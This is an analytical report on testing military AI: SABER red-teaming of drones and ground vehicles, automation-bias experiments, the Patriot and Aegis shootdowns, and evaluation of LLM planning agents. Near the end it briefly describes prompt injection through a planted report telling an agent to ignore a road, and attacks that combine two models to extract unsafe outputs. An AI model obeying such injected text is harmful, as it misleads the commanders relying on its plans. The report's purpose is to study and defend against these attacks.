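SABER, announced in March 2025, concentrates on attack. DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) explains that researchers had mostly demonstrated attacks in laboratories, where they controlled the data and could see the model's inner workings. SABER's attackers are supposed to combine physical tricks, cyber attack and electronic warfare against systems that forces could deploy within three years. They have two nine-month exercises, one against a self-driving ground vehicle and one against a drone, with four experiments in each. They will tell the systems' developers what they find, but the programme does not include fixing the systems.

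Bastian's presentation scores the attackers with this formula:

R = 1 / (θ₁P + θ₂T + θ₃C)

For the ground vehicle, P is its average speed under attack divided by its normal speed. T and C are the time and cost of producing the attack, both normalised, and the three weights (θ) add up to one. A higher R means a more effective team, and DARPA aims for R to be 40 per cent higher in the fourth experiment than in the first.

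The formula can give the same score to an attack that slows the vehicle and one that doesn't. With equal weights, an attack that cuts the vehicle's speed by three-quarters (P = 0.25), with T and C both at 0.5, scores 2.4. So does an attack that has no effect on speed (P = 1) but is quick and cheap enough for T and C to be 0.125 each. DARPA can reduce this problem by giving more weight to P, but an official deciding whether to field the vehicle would still need to see P, T and C separately.

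No SABER results appear to be public as of early December 2026, and participants need DARPA's approval to publish. So far, the program provides a plan for testing AI under attack but no public evidence of how vulnerable the vehicles are. Companies were still announcing their roles this year. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) reported a $3.9 million contract in February, and Kitware (2026), a software company developing physical attacks, announced a two-year, $4 million contract in May. SABER's partners include the Pentagon's operational test office, which could bring the methods into ordinary weapons testing.

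### When the attackers fail

Suppose the army's four attackers use up their ten days and the drone still finds the tanks. Testers cannot apply the 3/n rule to the failed attacks, because they are not a random sample of what an enemy might try. Another team might think of the striped net on its first morning.

*ARMOR++* (2026), for example, tested software that detects fake images. The detector had undergone adversarial training, in which developers include altered images among the training examples. The altered images made up half of each batch, and no pixel value in them changed by more than 8 on a scale of 255. The strongest conventional attack succeeded 6 per cent of the time, but a new attack that uses AI agents to combine several methods succeeded 20 per cent of the time. Testers who tried only the conventional attacks would have underestimated the weakness by a factor of about three.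 The new attack was not tailored to the defence, so a determined enemy might do better still.

A useful report would therefore describe the failed attack, for example by saying that four people with a copy of the model tried for ten days to hide a tank from it and could not. Officials can compare that with the effort they think the enemy could make. The comparison is rough because, as the Department of Defense warns, testers' assumptions about an adversary may not match the real one. Bruce Draper, who managed GARD, pointed out in Open Source Initiative's *How to secure AI systems* that encryption experts can relate a key's length to the security it provides, but AI has no equivalent measure.

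### Proofs, extra sensors and faster updates

Mathematical proof can remove the dependence on the attackers' imagination, within narrow bounds. Suppose a very simple detector reports a tank when its score is above zero, and calculates the score from two measurements:

score = 3a − 2b

If a is 0.6 and b is 0.5, the score is 0.8. If an enemy can change each measurement by up to 0.1, the worst case is that a falls to 0.5 and b rises to 0.6, which still leaves a score of 0.3. This calculation covers every permitted change, including those nobody thought to test. If the enemy can change each measurement by up to 0.2, the worst score is −0.2 and the guarantee fails.

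These calculations are much harder for real networks, which have many layers. The Department of Defense cites a tool from 2018 that verified safety properties of a network with 10,000 neurons, far smaller than a large language model. It also notes that proofs usually assume exact arithmetic, while computers round their numbers. Later tools may handle larger networks, but they would not help anyone write a formula for every way to disguise a tank. A proof about small pixel changes does not cover a disguise such as a cardboard box. It also does not show that the original answer was right, since a model can consistently call a lorry a tank.

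Training a model to resist attacks can also make it less accurate in ordinary use. Draper described this as giving up a little accuracy for robustness, and the Department of Defense describes a similar trade-off between average and worst-case performance. For the drone, even a small loss of accuracy might mean more false alarms than the analysts can check.

Using several sensors can make deception harder, because paint that fools a camera may not fool a heat sensor or radar. Suppose each of the three independently finds 95 per cent of tanks and wrongly marks one in 1,000 other vehicles. If the drone raises an alarm whenever any sensor does, false alarms roughly triple. If it waits for all three to agree, it finds only about 86 per cent of tanks. If it requires two of the three, it finds more than 99 per cent, with about three false alarms per million other vehicles.

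Those figures assume that the sensors make mistakes independently, but an enemy will try to make them fail together. One disguise that defeated two of them would defeat the vote. For this reason, DARPA expects its attackers to consider several sensors. Extra sensors also add weight, cost and power use, which matter a lot on a small drone.

The remaining option is to accept that some attacks will succeed and update the model quickly, as forces in Ukraine have had to do with their drones. Draper does not expect any defence to stay perfect, and wants developers to use common tools so that a new defence can spread rapidly. But testing each update takes time, and if the new training data come from the battlefield, the enemy may have poisoned them. The army can limit the damage by keeping the previous version ready to restore and rerunning a fixed set of ordinary trials and past attacks before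 each release.

### Who should know about a weakness

GARD published its research and tools for anyone to use, whereas SABER is a Secret programme, and people need a security clearance to take part in its exercises. Draper argued in MeriTalk that openness had improved cryptography by letting outsiders try to break it. He also told the Open Source Initiative that countries buy and share one another's software, so secure American software is of limited use if an ally's is vulnerable.

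The comparison with cryptography supports publishing methods more strongly than publishing particular weaknesses. A good cipher stays secure when its design is public, because its users keep a separate key secret and can change it. The drone's model has no such key. If testers publish a photograph of the striped net, any enemy tank crew can exploit the weakness by copying the net until the army has retrained the model, tested it again and installed it on every drone.

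Keeping the net secret may also leave an ally that flies the same drone unaware that its tank reports are unreliable. Clearance rules limit how many people can try to attack the net, so a failed attack is less reassuring. A reasonable compromise is to publish general methods, as GARD did, and share specific weaknesses privately with every force that uses the system.

The brigade flying the drone also needs a warning before the fix arrives. Testers could tell the brigade's analysts to check stretches of road where the drone reports nothing, without revealing which net defeats it. The analysts would then have to watch much of the video that the drone was supposed to screen for them.

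## Testing the operator and the machine together

An analyst who has heard that the drone misses some tanks may catch a few of the missed ones, but may also start to doubt correct reports. The brigade acts on what the analyst and the drone produce together, and testers cannot work out how accurate that is by scoring the two separately.

In a task where every aircraft is either friendly or hostile, an algorithm might classify 90 per cent of aircraft correctly and an operator working alone 80 per cent, with unrelated mistakes. Out of 100 aircraft, both would be right about 72 and both wrong about 2. They would disagree about the other 26, and the algorithm would be right about 18 of those. If the operator settled every disagreement correctly, the team would score 98 per cent. If the operator tossed a coin each time, the team would score about 85 per cent, which is worse than the algorithm alone.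 To improve on the algorithm, the operator has to settle more than 69 per cent of the disagreements correctly.

### Measuring reliance

Overreliance means accepting a machine's output when it is wrong. It often results from automation bias, the tendency to accept output without enough checking. The operator may act on bad advice or fail to act because the machine gave no warning. Underreliance means rejecting output that is right. Researchers call the tendency to do this algorithm aversion.

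Testers can measure overreliance and underreliance by planting errors. Suppose an analyst reviews 200 of the drone's reports, 20 of which testers have falsified. The analyst accepts 6 of the 20 false reports, an overreliance rate of 30 per cent, and rejects 18 of the 180 correct ones, an underreliance rate of 10 per cent. The analyst is right about 88 per cent of all the reports. Somebody who approved every report without looking would score 90 per cent, so testers need to report the two rates separately. They should also have analysts judge some of the video without the drone's advice, because an analyst who accepts a false report of a tank might have made the same mistake alone.

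Planting an error in one case out of ten can distort the test, because a good drone would make far fewer. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Analysts who keep finding planted errors will probably become more watchful than they would be in the field. A better test uses many analysts and plants a single error for each, late in an ordinary shift.

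Decision time helps show whether operators are checking the reports. If it takes 20 seconds to compare a vehicle with the reference pictures and analysts approve most reports in four seconds, they are not making the comparison. Testers can measure workload by counting reports and other duties and asking analysts how hard they are working. The Department of Defense also wants cognitive and physiological measurements of operators.

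Testers should also compare analysts' confidence with their accuracy in different conditions, as they do for a model. About 90 per cent of the decisions that analysts are 90 per cent sure of should be correct. If accuracy falls to 60 per cent at dusk and confidence stays at 90 per cent, the analysts' trust is not calibrated, even if their daytime results are good.

Measures for teams of people and machines are less settled than those for algorithms, and the Department of Defense concedes in its guidebook on autonomous systems that its own are not yet comprehensive or mature. It recommends assessing situational awareness, meaning whether operators perceive what is happening, understand it and can predict what comes next. Richard and colleagues point out that operators can judge how much to rely on a system only if its level of performance has been defined.

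### An experiment in nine countries

The largest experiment on this subject to use a military task tested members of the public. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) surveyed about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries: the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and Britain. The samples were nationally representative except in Russia and China, where they covered only urban adults.

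Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an adversary's, using features such as the shape of its wings and tail. They did five untimed practice rounds with feedback, then ten rounds in which they had either 10 or 7 seconds to answer and some features were partly or fully hidden. In most of these rounds, they then received a suggestion from an AI algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer. The survey described this adviser as either extensively tested and trained or still in testing and training. Horowitz and Kahn chose at random whether the suggestion was right.

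Participants changed their answers 23 per cent of the time after receiving a suggestion. Their likelihood of switching after AI advice varied with their background in AI, which Horowitz and Kahn measured with an index of knowledge, familiarity and experience. With other factors held constant, the probability was 20 per cent for people with the least background, 25 per cent for people with somewhat more, and 16 per cent for people with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this pattern to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding of it.

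But the experiment's main measure counts any change of answer, including a change from wrong to right. Participants averaged only 2.65 correct answers out of five in practice, barely better than guessing, so many had good reason to consider advice from a supposedly well-tested source. The top of the curve also depends on few people, since only 25 of the 9,016 participants answered both questions about AI correctly. The experiment is therefore better evidence about who follows advice than about who follows it too much.

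### The same test at West Point

Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to the West Point cadets whose attitudes they surveyed, and compared their results with those of young members of the public from the nine-country experiment. They describe the result as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population. They measured overreliance only in the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against the picture.

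When the AI was wrong, cadets followed it an estimated 8.3 per cent of the time, compared with 18.2 per cent for the public. Kahn and colleagues also report this kind of mistake as a share of all trials, including those with correct advice, which gives lower rates of 3.9 and 9.0 per cent.

Kahn and colleagues' figures for underreliance, 44.4 per cent for cadets and 45.1 per cent for the public, are much harder to interpret. The calculation for cadets covers 516 rounds, nearly all of the roughly 524 easier rounds in which they should have received AI advice, so it seems to include rounds in which the cadet and the AI agreed from the start. If so, a cadet who had the right answer and kept it would count as averse to algorithms. The researchers acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in a first answer. The experiment supports the finding that cadets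 were less prone to overreliance, but it does not give a usable estimate of underreliance.

Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the survey described the adviser as extensively tested, and it made little difference whether the adviser was a person or an AI. Kahn and colleagues interpret this as better calibrated trust. Responding to test results is generally sensible, but an operator's trust will be well calibrated only to the extent that the test report is accurate. In this experiment, the description of the adviser was unrelated to whether the advice was right.

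The cadets were also better at the task, getting 77 per cent of the practice rounds right compared with 52 per cent for the public, but the gap in overreliance remained after Kahn and colleagues allowed for this. The design could not detect failures to act when a machine gives no warning, which is how an analyst would miss a tank under the striped net. A student identifying pictures for a little course credit is also in a very different situation from a sergeant who thinks a missile is coming.

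### Time, experience and explanations

Participants in the nine-country experiment were about three percentage points more likely to change their answers in the harder rounds. Those rounds combined time pressure with hidden features and always came last, so the result does not show how much time pressure alone mattered. Testers who want to know how many seconds an operator needs should vary the time and keep the pictures the same.

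Experience can make people rely on AI more or less. People who got every practice round right changed their answers after AI advice 18 per cent of the time, compared with more than 25 per cent for those who got none right. Skill at the task seems to make people more willing to keep their own answers. But if Lyell and Coiera are right, months of accurate advice may make an operator check it less. Testers should therefore include operators who have used the system for a long time as well as those who have just finished the course.

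A 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that explanations can also increase misplaced trust if they are too simple or too demanding, especially among people who know little about AI. It found that the most effective designs prompt people to question an output and verify it independently.

An average score may hide an increase in the number of wrong recommendations that operators accept. Suppose 90 per cent of a system's recommendations are right, and operators accept 80 per cent of the right ones and 30 per cent of the wrong ones. After engineers add explanations, operators accept 90 per cent of the right ones and 50 per cent of the wrong ones. If each decision has only two possible answers, the share of correct decisions rises from 79 to 86 per cent. But operators now act on five wrong recommendations in every 100 instead of three. The overall improvement might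 justify that increase when operators are sorting photographs, but not when they are firing missiles.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three people. Patriot is a ground-based air-defence system whose computer classifies targets. The computer used programmed criteria, not a learned model, but the crews still had to decide when to trust its classifications.

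Patriot did well at its main job, defending against ballistic missiles. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Secretary of Defense, found that crews engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, with eight successes and one probable success. Patriot was not assigned to shoot down aircraft, but crews could fire in self-defence at anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars.

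Patriot's operating protocol was largely automatic, and the Army trained operators to trust the software. The board accepted that heavy missile attacks would require such a design. But in Iraq the coalition flew about 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for each of the nine missiles that Patriot engaged. Patriot shot down two friendly aircraft, only about one for every 20,000 sorties, but they made up 18 per cent of the eleven targets it engaged. When friendly aircraft far outnumber missiles, even a low error rate can make a large share of the targets friendly. The army's drone has the same difficulty on a road where almost every vehicle is a lorry.

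The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) gives the fullest account of the first shootdown. Before dawn on 23 March, a British Tornado began its descent towards an air base in Kuwait. Its flight path met the Patriot computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, which were very broad because they covered missiles from all over the world. A symbol on the Patriot crew's display showed a missile coming straight at them. The battery sent the aircraft an electronic request to identify itself as friendly and received no reply.

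The crew had about a minute to decide. They fired, and the missile killed both men in the Tornado. The inquiry found that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The training focused on generic threats rather than on those Iraq posed or on recognising false alarms.

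They also had little to check the symbol against. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach their battalion headquarters only through a radio relay with another battery. They could not see the wider airspace. All coalition aircraft used an unencrypted identification code as well as the encrypted one, but the battery did not have the unencrypted code loaded. The Tornado's identification system had a fault, most likely a loss of power that produced no warning in the cockpit.

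The second shootdown involved more people. On 2 April a Patriot battery mistook a US Navy F/A-18 near Karbala for an Iraqi missile and reported it to a command centre, which labelled the aircraft's path as a missile track. Seconds later, a second battery made the same mistake and concluded that it was itself the target. According to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), investigators found that the matching reports made everyone "increasingly confident". The command centre ordered the launch of two missiles, which killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. The published summary did not explain the original misclassification.

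Agreement between the two batteries was weak evidence because both used the same kind of radar and software and could make the same mistake. The command centre could have questioned their reports but instead added to the batteries' confidence.

Philip Coyle, a former head of the Pentagon's operational test office, thought the firing rules were too loose. He told the Los Angeles Times in *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a 'Friendly Fire' Failing* that almost any aircraft over Iraq was American or British, so if Patriot could not distinguish aircraft from missiles, it needed "much more restrictive rules of engagement". But under tighter rules, a crew might have died because it waited while a real anti-radiation missile approached.

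The British inquiry led to recommendations that every aircraft check its identification system with a controller after take-off, and that engineers modify the Tornado to show a cockpit warning if the system failed. The Ministry of Defence said in May 2004 that it was implementing them. The Defense Science Board called for safe return corridors for aircraft, better sharing of data and more operator control over Patriot, which would require new software, displays and training. It also wanted the Pentagon to fix the encrypted identification system, which had performed poorly in many exercises. The board was puzzled that nobody had mustered the resolve to fix it already.

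### Aegis and the opposite mistake

More operator control would not have prevented the best-known accident involving Aegis, the US Navy's shipboard air-defence system. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655. Kahn and colleagues write that Aegis had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected this and relied on their own mistaken judgement. This was the opposite of the error in Kuwait, where the Patriot crew had trusted a wrong classification.

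The Patriot battery that shot down the Tornado was working almost alone, while an Aegis cruiser has a captain and a team in its combat information centre. Yet in December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over the Red Sea during a Houthi attack. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the ship had identified the jet as a Houthi anti-ship missile. According to Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire*, the Navy's investigation concluded that the captain had low situational awareness and that the team could not help him regain it. Crews across the strike group had often worked long shifts on limited sleep. Air Force Times's *Five minutes of chaos* reports that the Navy relieved the captain of command the following month.

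These accidents show that adding people or giving them more control is not enough if the people are exhausted or have lost track of the battle. They cannot settle whether the Army or the Navy had the better practice, because the threats, sensors and numbers of friendly aircraft were too different. The Defense Science Board also listed Aegis, Patriot and airborne radar aircraft among the systems that armed forces wrongly assumed were routinely sharing data. Tests of a new air-defence algorithm should therefore use tired crews and broken data links, and count both the correct warnings that crews ignore and the wrong ones they accept.

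### What a person's approval requires

A rule that a person must approve each attack is supposed to keep people in control. Both Patriot launches followed a human decision, so approval alone is clearly not enough. Richard and colleagues likewise warn against assuming human oversight from the mere presence of an operator. The operator must be able to recognise a wrong recommendation and stop it, which requires at least:

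- **Time.** The operator needs long enough to check the target, including when several reports arrive together.
- **Independent information.** The operator needs a source that does not share the machine's likely errors. A second screen showing the same classification is no help.
- **Authority to refuse.** Refusing must stop the attack, and so must doing nothing. Operators must also know that commanders will not punish a reasonable refusal.
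- **Skill.** The operator must be able to judge the target without the machine and know the conditions in which the machine tends to fail.

The Patriot crew in Kuwait had a minute to decide whether to fire, almost no independent information and no training focused on false alarms. The rules allowed them to fire but, as far as the British summary shows, did not require them to. Even so, their training to engage early made them less likely to hold fire.

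An army can test whether these conditions exist. Suppose it wants its artillery to fire on the drone's reports once an analyst has approved each one. It could have 60 analysts each work a normal shift in a simulator, with the usual mix of reports, interruptions and other duties. Near the end of the shift, the drone labels a friendly supply lorry as an enemy tank. If none of the 60 approves the strike, the 95 per cent upper bound on the approval rate for this kind of error is about 5 per cent, by the 3/n rule. Testers must also check how many real tanks the analysts reject, because an analyst who refused every strike would also refuse the one on the lorry.

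Further groups of analysts judge the same lorry, each with one condition changed. Giving one group ten seconds instead of a minute shows how much the result depends on time. Another group works without the map of friendly positions. If they do just as well, the original group probably wasn't using the map. A third group hears an officer on the radio demanding a quick decision, which tests whether analysts still use their authority to refuse under pressure. The last group judges the video without the drone's label. If they cannot tell the lorry from a tank either, an analyst's approval adds very little protection.

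This would take 300 analysts, more than many armies could spare. Groups of 20 would reduce the total to 100, but even if a group made no wrong approvals, the upper bound on its true rate of wrong approvals would be about 14 per cent. The results would probably still be too favourable, because analysts in a simulator do not fear for their lives. The Department of Defense cautions that methods for testing these teams assume people respond predictably, which may not be true under stress.

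Sometimes a test will show that no operator could check each target in the time available, as might happen when dozens of missiles arrive at once. The army would then have to fire more slowly or stop claiming that individual approvals provide control. People can still control such a system by deciding in advance where it may fire, for how long and at what. The British inquiry thought the Patriot's criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known Iraqi threat. People could have made that change before the war, when they had much more than a minute to decide.

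## Assessing language models and AI agents for headquarters work

Officers in a headquarters usually have longer than the Patriot crew, who had about a minute to judge one symbol on a screen, but they may have to judge a 40-page plan that a language model drafted in seconds. Language models learn from very large amounts of text and write answers to requests. Pentagon staff already have a choice of models on GenAI.mil, where two more joined Google's Gemini at the end of August 2026, as Vincent (2026) reports in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*.

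### What staffs ask for

Perry lists uses for these models at nearly every stage of American joint planning. A model can summarise intelligence and orders from higher headquarters. It can also propose courses of action, the alternative ways of carrying out a mission that a staff normally prepares for the commander to choose from. It can then play the enemy's response to each one, compare them and draft the written order. Once the operation begins, the model can write situation reports and point out delays.

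Summaries are fairly easy to score. Testers might scatter 20 facts that a commander needs through 100 reports and ask for a one-page summary. If the page contains 17 of the facts and one statement that no report supports, testers count three omissions and one invention, which resemble the drone's missed tanks and false alarms. They should also try leading questions, because language models tend to agree with their users. One officer might ask whether the reports confirm that the enemy is withdrawing, and another whether the same reports confirm that the enemy is about to attack. If the model answers yes to both, neither officer can rely on its answer.

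Proposed targets are harder to assess because testers can't look up whether destroying a building would help the campaign. They can check whether the building stands at the stated coordinates, whether it is on a list of protected sites and how old the information is.

### Scoring a plan

An army never learns how its rejected plans would have gone, so testers have no correct answer to compare a whole plan against, but they can score parts of it. If a model proposes to resupply a cut-off battalion by road at night, ordinary software can check whether the lorries have enough fuel, the bridges can bear their weight and the convoy can arrive before dawn. These checks don't depend on what the enemy does, so a plan that fails any of them is wrong.

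Plans can also pass every check and still be poor. A model that offered ten slight variations on one obvious route might score 100 per cent for feasibility but give the commander no real choice. Testers therefore need to know how much the options differ and whether they leave out any that experienced planners identified beforehand.

Experts can judge a plan's quality if they don't know who wrote it. Testers would mix the model's plans with those of human staffs, put them all in the same format and have several officers rank them separately. If the officers disagree widely about a plan, its average ranking means little. A wargame adds an opponent who reacts, but its results depend on the designers' assumptions about the enemy, and a model could exploit a mistake in the rules.

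Having another language model do the judging would be much cheaper. Richard and colleagues cite a benchmark in which no such judge did well on every type of task. In another study they cite, researchers rewrote an agent's stated reasoning but left its actions unchanged, and the judges' false-positive rates rose by up to 90 per cent. Richard and colleagues would use these judges to explore results and decide what people should look at first, but not to certify a system.

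### The Air Force's planning experiments

The most detailed public figures on AI-generated plans come from the US Air Force's DASH experiments (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). Software teams, mostly from industry, spend two weeks building tools for battle managers, the people who direct aircraft and weapons during an operation. According to the military communications association AFCEA, the first experiment, in April 2025, focused on determining which actions are possible, permissible and desirable against something the crew has detected. The Air Force said the tools made this seven times faster without adding mistakes.

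The second experiment, that summer, dealt with choosing weapons for targets. People produced three options in about 16 minutes, while the AI tools produced ten in about eight seconds. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) calculates this as a 400-fold difference in speed. But Major General Robert Claude of the Space Force said some of the machines' options would not have worked. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, he gave the example that a tool might match an infrared-guided weapon to a target without allowing for cloud. An officer skimming the list could easily miss such an error.

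The official account, the Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025), said the tools were about as accurate as people. This fits Claude's remarks if the people made mistakes too. The account also said that one change to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70 per cent to more than 90, but the higher figure is a projection, not a test result.

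Two companies each generated more than 6,000 options for about 20 problems in an hour, or roughly 300 per problem. If 70 per cent were valid, the list for each problem would contain 90 invalid options, and an officer who spent a minute on each option would need five hours to check the list. A better measure of speed would be the time until somebody has a checked plan.

In the third experiment, in September 2025, American, Canadian and British personnel had to produce complete courses of action for tasks such as planning airstrikes, moving aircraft from a damaged base and protecting a disabled ship. According to Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, the Air Force's own account, people typically took about 19 minutes, and 48 per cent of their options were viable and tactically valid. The AI tools took less than a minute, and the best of them reached 97 per cent.

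Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the programme, qualified this comparison in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organisers had deliberately put participants under stress and given them problems outside their normal training. Most knew air operations, and one had only two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Everyone received about 20 pages of new material beforehand, which people often forgot or misremembered. The company with the best tool had reworked all of it into a form its software could use. Ohlund also said that none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use, and that drafting courses of action was only one of 13 steps towards a plan a force could carry out.

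The result is still impressive for software working on unfamiliar problems, but it compares the best tool with people in general. The gap might have been much smaller with the average tool or the best human crew. Henley does not say how many plans the evaluators judged, or whether they knew which ones came from machines.

The simulation did not fully include weather, so organisers added effects such as airfield closures by hand. Claude's example from the previous experiment was a tool that overlooked cloud. A test with limited weather gave little assurance that the developers had fixed this kind of mistake.

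Some participants grew more confident as they used the tools. First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen was sceptical at first but came to see the outputs as a good starting point, describing some as "about 80% solutions". Claude expected people to keep checking the options for the foreseeable future, and said two weeks was too short for developers to build in the necessary safeguards.

A fairer trial would give experienced planners familiar problems, have some teams use the tool and others work without it, and count the time spent preparing data. *Media Monitor* (2026), a Newsroom America item about an e-book from the AI company Scale AI, describes a test closer to this, in which planning teams finished their analysis of a mission 36 per cent faster than control groups, with work of equal or better quality. But the item does not name the organisation that ran the test or give the number of teams, so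 the result is hard to assess.

In May 2026 the Air Force linked all three kinds of tool in an experiment called MASH. Henley, in *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*, quotes a captain whose team completed five or six taskings in the time one had taken a week earlier. The week of practice may explain some of that gain. Ohlund told DefenseScoop, in *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026), that the data were still being analyzed. He described early trends in speed but did not say what share of the plans were usable. Another DASH experiment followed in July. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* describes changing rules of engagement and decisions with "no perfect answer", but it does not report the share of usable plans either.

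### Fifty steps at 99 per cent

When tools work in a chain, one tool's mistake becomes the next one's input. AI agents can form much longer chains than the three tools in MASH. Suppose an agent takes 50 steps to draft a supply plan, each step succeeds 99 per cent of the time regardless of the others, and the plan is right only if every step succeeds. The chance of a correct plan is:

0.99^50 ≈ 0.61

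About four plans in ten would contain an error, even though a tester who examined single steps would report 99 per cent success. For 95 per cent of the plans to contain no errors, each step would have to succeed about 99.9 per cent of the time.

This model underestimates the chance of a correct plan when mistakes cluster. If the 1 per cent of failed steps all came from one plan in 100, in which the agent had loaded the wrong map, the other 99 plans would be faultless. The model also assumes that no mistakes are corrected. If the agent or a separate check caught and repaired nine mistakes out of ten, the chance of a correct plan would rise to about 95 per cent. Some mistakes, such as a misspelt village name in a covering note, don't matter.

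The model can also overestimate the agent's chance of success. The 99 per cent figure may come from short tests, and an agent may do worse at step 40, when it has a long record to keep track of. The 61 per cent figure also doesn't measure how bad the failures are. If the agent reads the wrong fuel figure at step 3, it can do every later calculation correctly and still strand the convoy.

Testers therefore need to run whole tasks and count each 50-step plan as one trial. Sixty faultless plans would contain 3,000 successful steps, but by the 3/n rule they would support only a claim that no more than about one plan in 20 is bad.

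They also need to repeat each task, because agents with the same average score can fail in different ways. One agent might always solve the same 80 of 100 problems and always fail the other 20. Another might solve any of the 100 on four attempts out of five. Both would score 80 per cent. Staff could learn not to give the first agent the problems it fails, but running it again would repeat the mistake. Officers could run the second agent several times on the same problem and investigate when its answers differed.

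### A gap in the Pentagon's test rules

The Pentagon's operational testers have no AI-specific manual for this work, because the December 2024 manual excludes reinforcement learning and generative AI, including language models, until test procedures for them mature. The department's general instruction on operational testing still applies, so a planning agent must still be tested. But each test team has to work out for itself how many times to repeat a request, what counts as a wrong answer and how to treat an agent's memory.

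Other guidance fills part of the gap. Two days after the manual took effect, the chief AI office announced a toolkit for managing the risks of generative AI, described in *GenAI Toolkit Operationalizes Guidelines & Guardrails Memo* (2024). The toolkit supports a governance memorandum and does not replace a procedure for operational tests. The guidebook that followed in February 2025 is for developmental testers of AI in general, and the later guidebook on autonomous systems does not cover most headquarters software.

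The Defense Acquisition University's *Policies and Guides Change Log* shows no revision of the manual between December 2024 and April 2026. The log may not record every change, but it lists the February 2025 guidebook, so the manual probably still had the gap in April 2026.

### Eight assumptions that agents weaken

Writing the missing procedures will be difficult, because agents don't fit the assumptions behind existing ones. Richard and colleagues screened 26 documents, mainly from American, British and NATO organisations, and extracted 240 testing practices. From what each practice assumes about the system under test, they identified eight assumptions in four groups. They argue that agents weaken all eight.

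| Group | What testers assume | How an agent weakens the assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Specifiability | They can sort the system's behaviour into classes and sample each one | Two similar requests can lead to very different chains of actions |
| Specifiability | They know what inputs the system will receive | The agent chooses which sources to consult |
| Specifiability | They know which tools and databases it will connect to | New tools and agents can join after approval |
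| Stability | Repeated trials sample one stable process | A small early difference can change every later step |
| Stability | Results stay valid until somebody declares a change | The agent's memory changes its behaviour without an update |
| Stability | The goal stays fixed | The agent reorders its priorities as events unfold |
| Composability | Tests of the parts help predict the whole | Agents pass one another text that nobody specified in advance |
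| Supervisability | A person can understand the system and stop it in time | The agent's work gets faster, harder to follow and larger in volume |

One of their examples best shows the problem with sorting behaviour into classes. An agent that allocates units proposes two moves. One would send a maintenance unit to a different support area, and the other would remove the unit protecting the main attack an hour before the attack begins. A tester who put both in a class called "unit reassignments" and checked only the first would miss the dangerous one.

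An enemy can also exploit an agent's freedom to choose its sources. A language model may treat a sentence in a document as an instruction, and attackers take advantage of this with a technique called prompt injection. If an enemy slipped a report containing the instruction to ignore a certain road into a database, the file could still pass every format check. Testers can plant similar instructions and see whether the agent follows them.

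An agent's memory can cause errors even without enemy interference. In another of the study's scenarios, an agent maintains a picture of the ships around a naval task group from one watch to the next. At 3 a.m., it might infer that a radar contact is a fishing boat and record it as one. The officer who takes over at 4 a.m. sees "fishing boat" and can't tell that this is an inference nobody has confirmed by sight. Testers have no prompt to re-examine the agent, because its software hasn't changed since they approved it.

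Agents that are safe individually can be unsafe when combined. Richard and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which an attacker obtained unsafe outputs from a combination of two models 43 per cent of the time, although each model alone had complied with fewer than 3 per cent of attacks. The models are old and the attacker combined them deliberately, so these percentages do not describe a current headquarters system. But the experiment shows why testers should attack the whole combined system.

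Richard and colleagues did not test any agents. They inferred most of the weaknesses from how agents work and from published descriptions of test methods. They note that classified programmes may already have solved some of the problems. The study is therefore good evidence that public test methods leave gaps, but it does not show how often a particular agent would fail.

### A plan from three agents

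One of their scenarios shows how several of these problems could affect a single plan. A commander gives a planning agent a campaign objective. The agent delegates supply, strikes and intelligence collection to three other agents, then combines their answers into courses of action. It remembers earlier planning sessions and revises the options when the weather, the enemy's positions or the intelligence changes.

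Suppose the objective is a port on the far side of a river. The supply agent has the brigade wait at the river until fuel arrives on day three. The strike agent schedules air strikes on the far bank for day two, on the assumption that the brigade will cross right after them. The collection agent sends drones to watch the crossing on day four. Each plan makes sense by itself, but together they give the enemy a day to recover from the strikes, and the drones arrive too late to watch the crossing.

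Human staffs check one another's assumptions as they coordinate. Richard and colleagues point out that this check disappears when an agent does the coordinating. Testing the three agents separately would not reveal the clash either, so testers have to run them together. Testers could require each agent to list the dates and positions it has assumed, then compare the lists with ordinary software.

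Testers should also give the agent the same problem perhaps 30 times, with the same data and the same starting memory. The plans will differ, but this is not necessarily a fault, because two good human staffs would also write different plans from the same order. Testers should look at where the plans differ. If the agent crosses by the northern bridge in 24 plans and rejects it as too exposed in the other six, it may have been weighing a close decision. If it states in those six that the bridge has collapsed, it has got a fact wrong in one group or the other.

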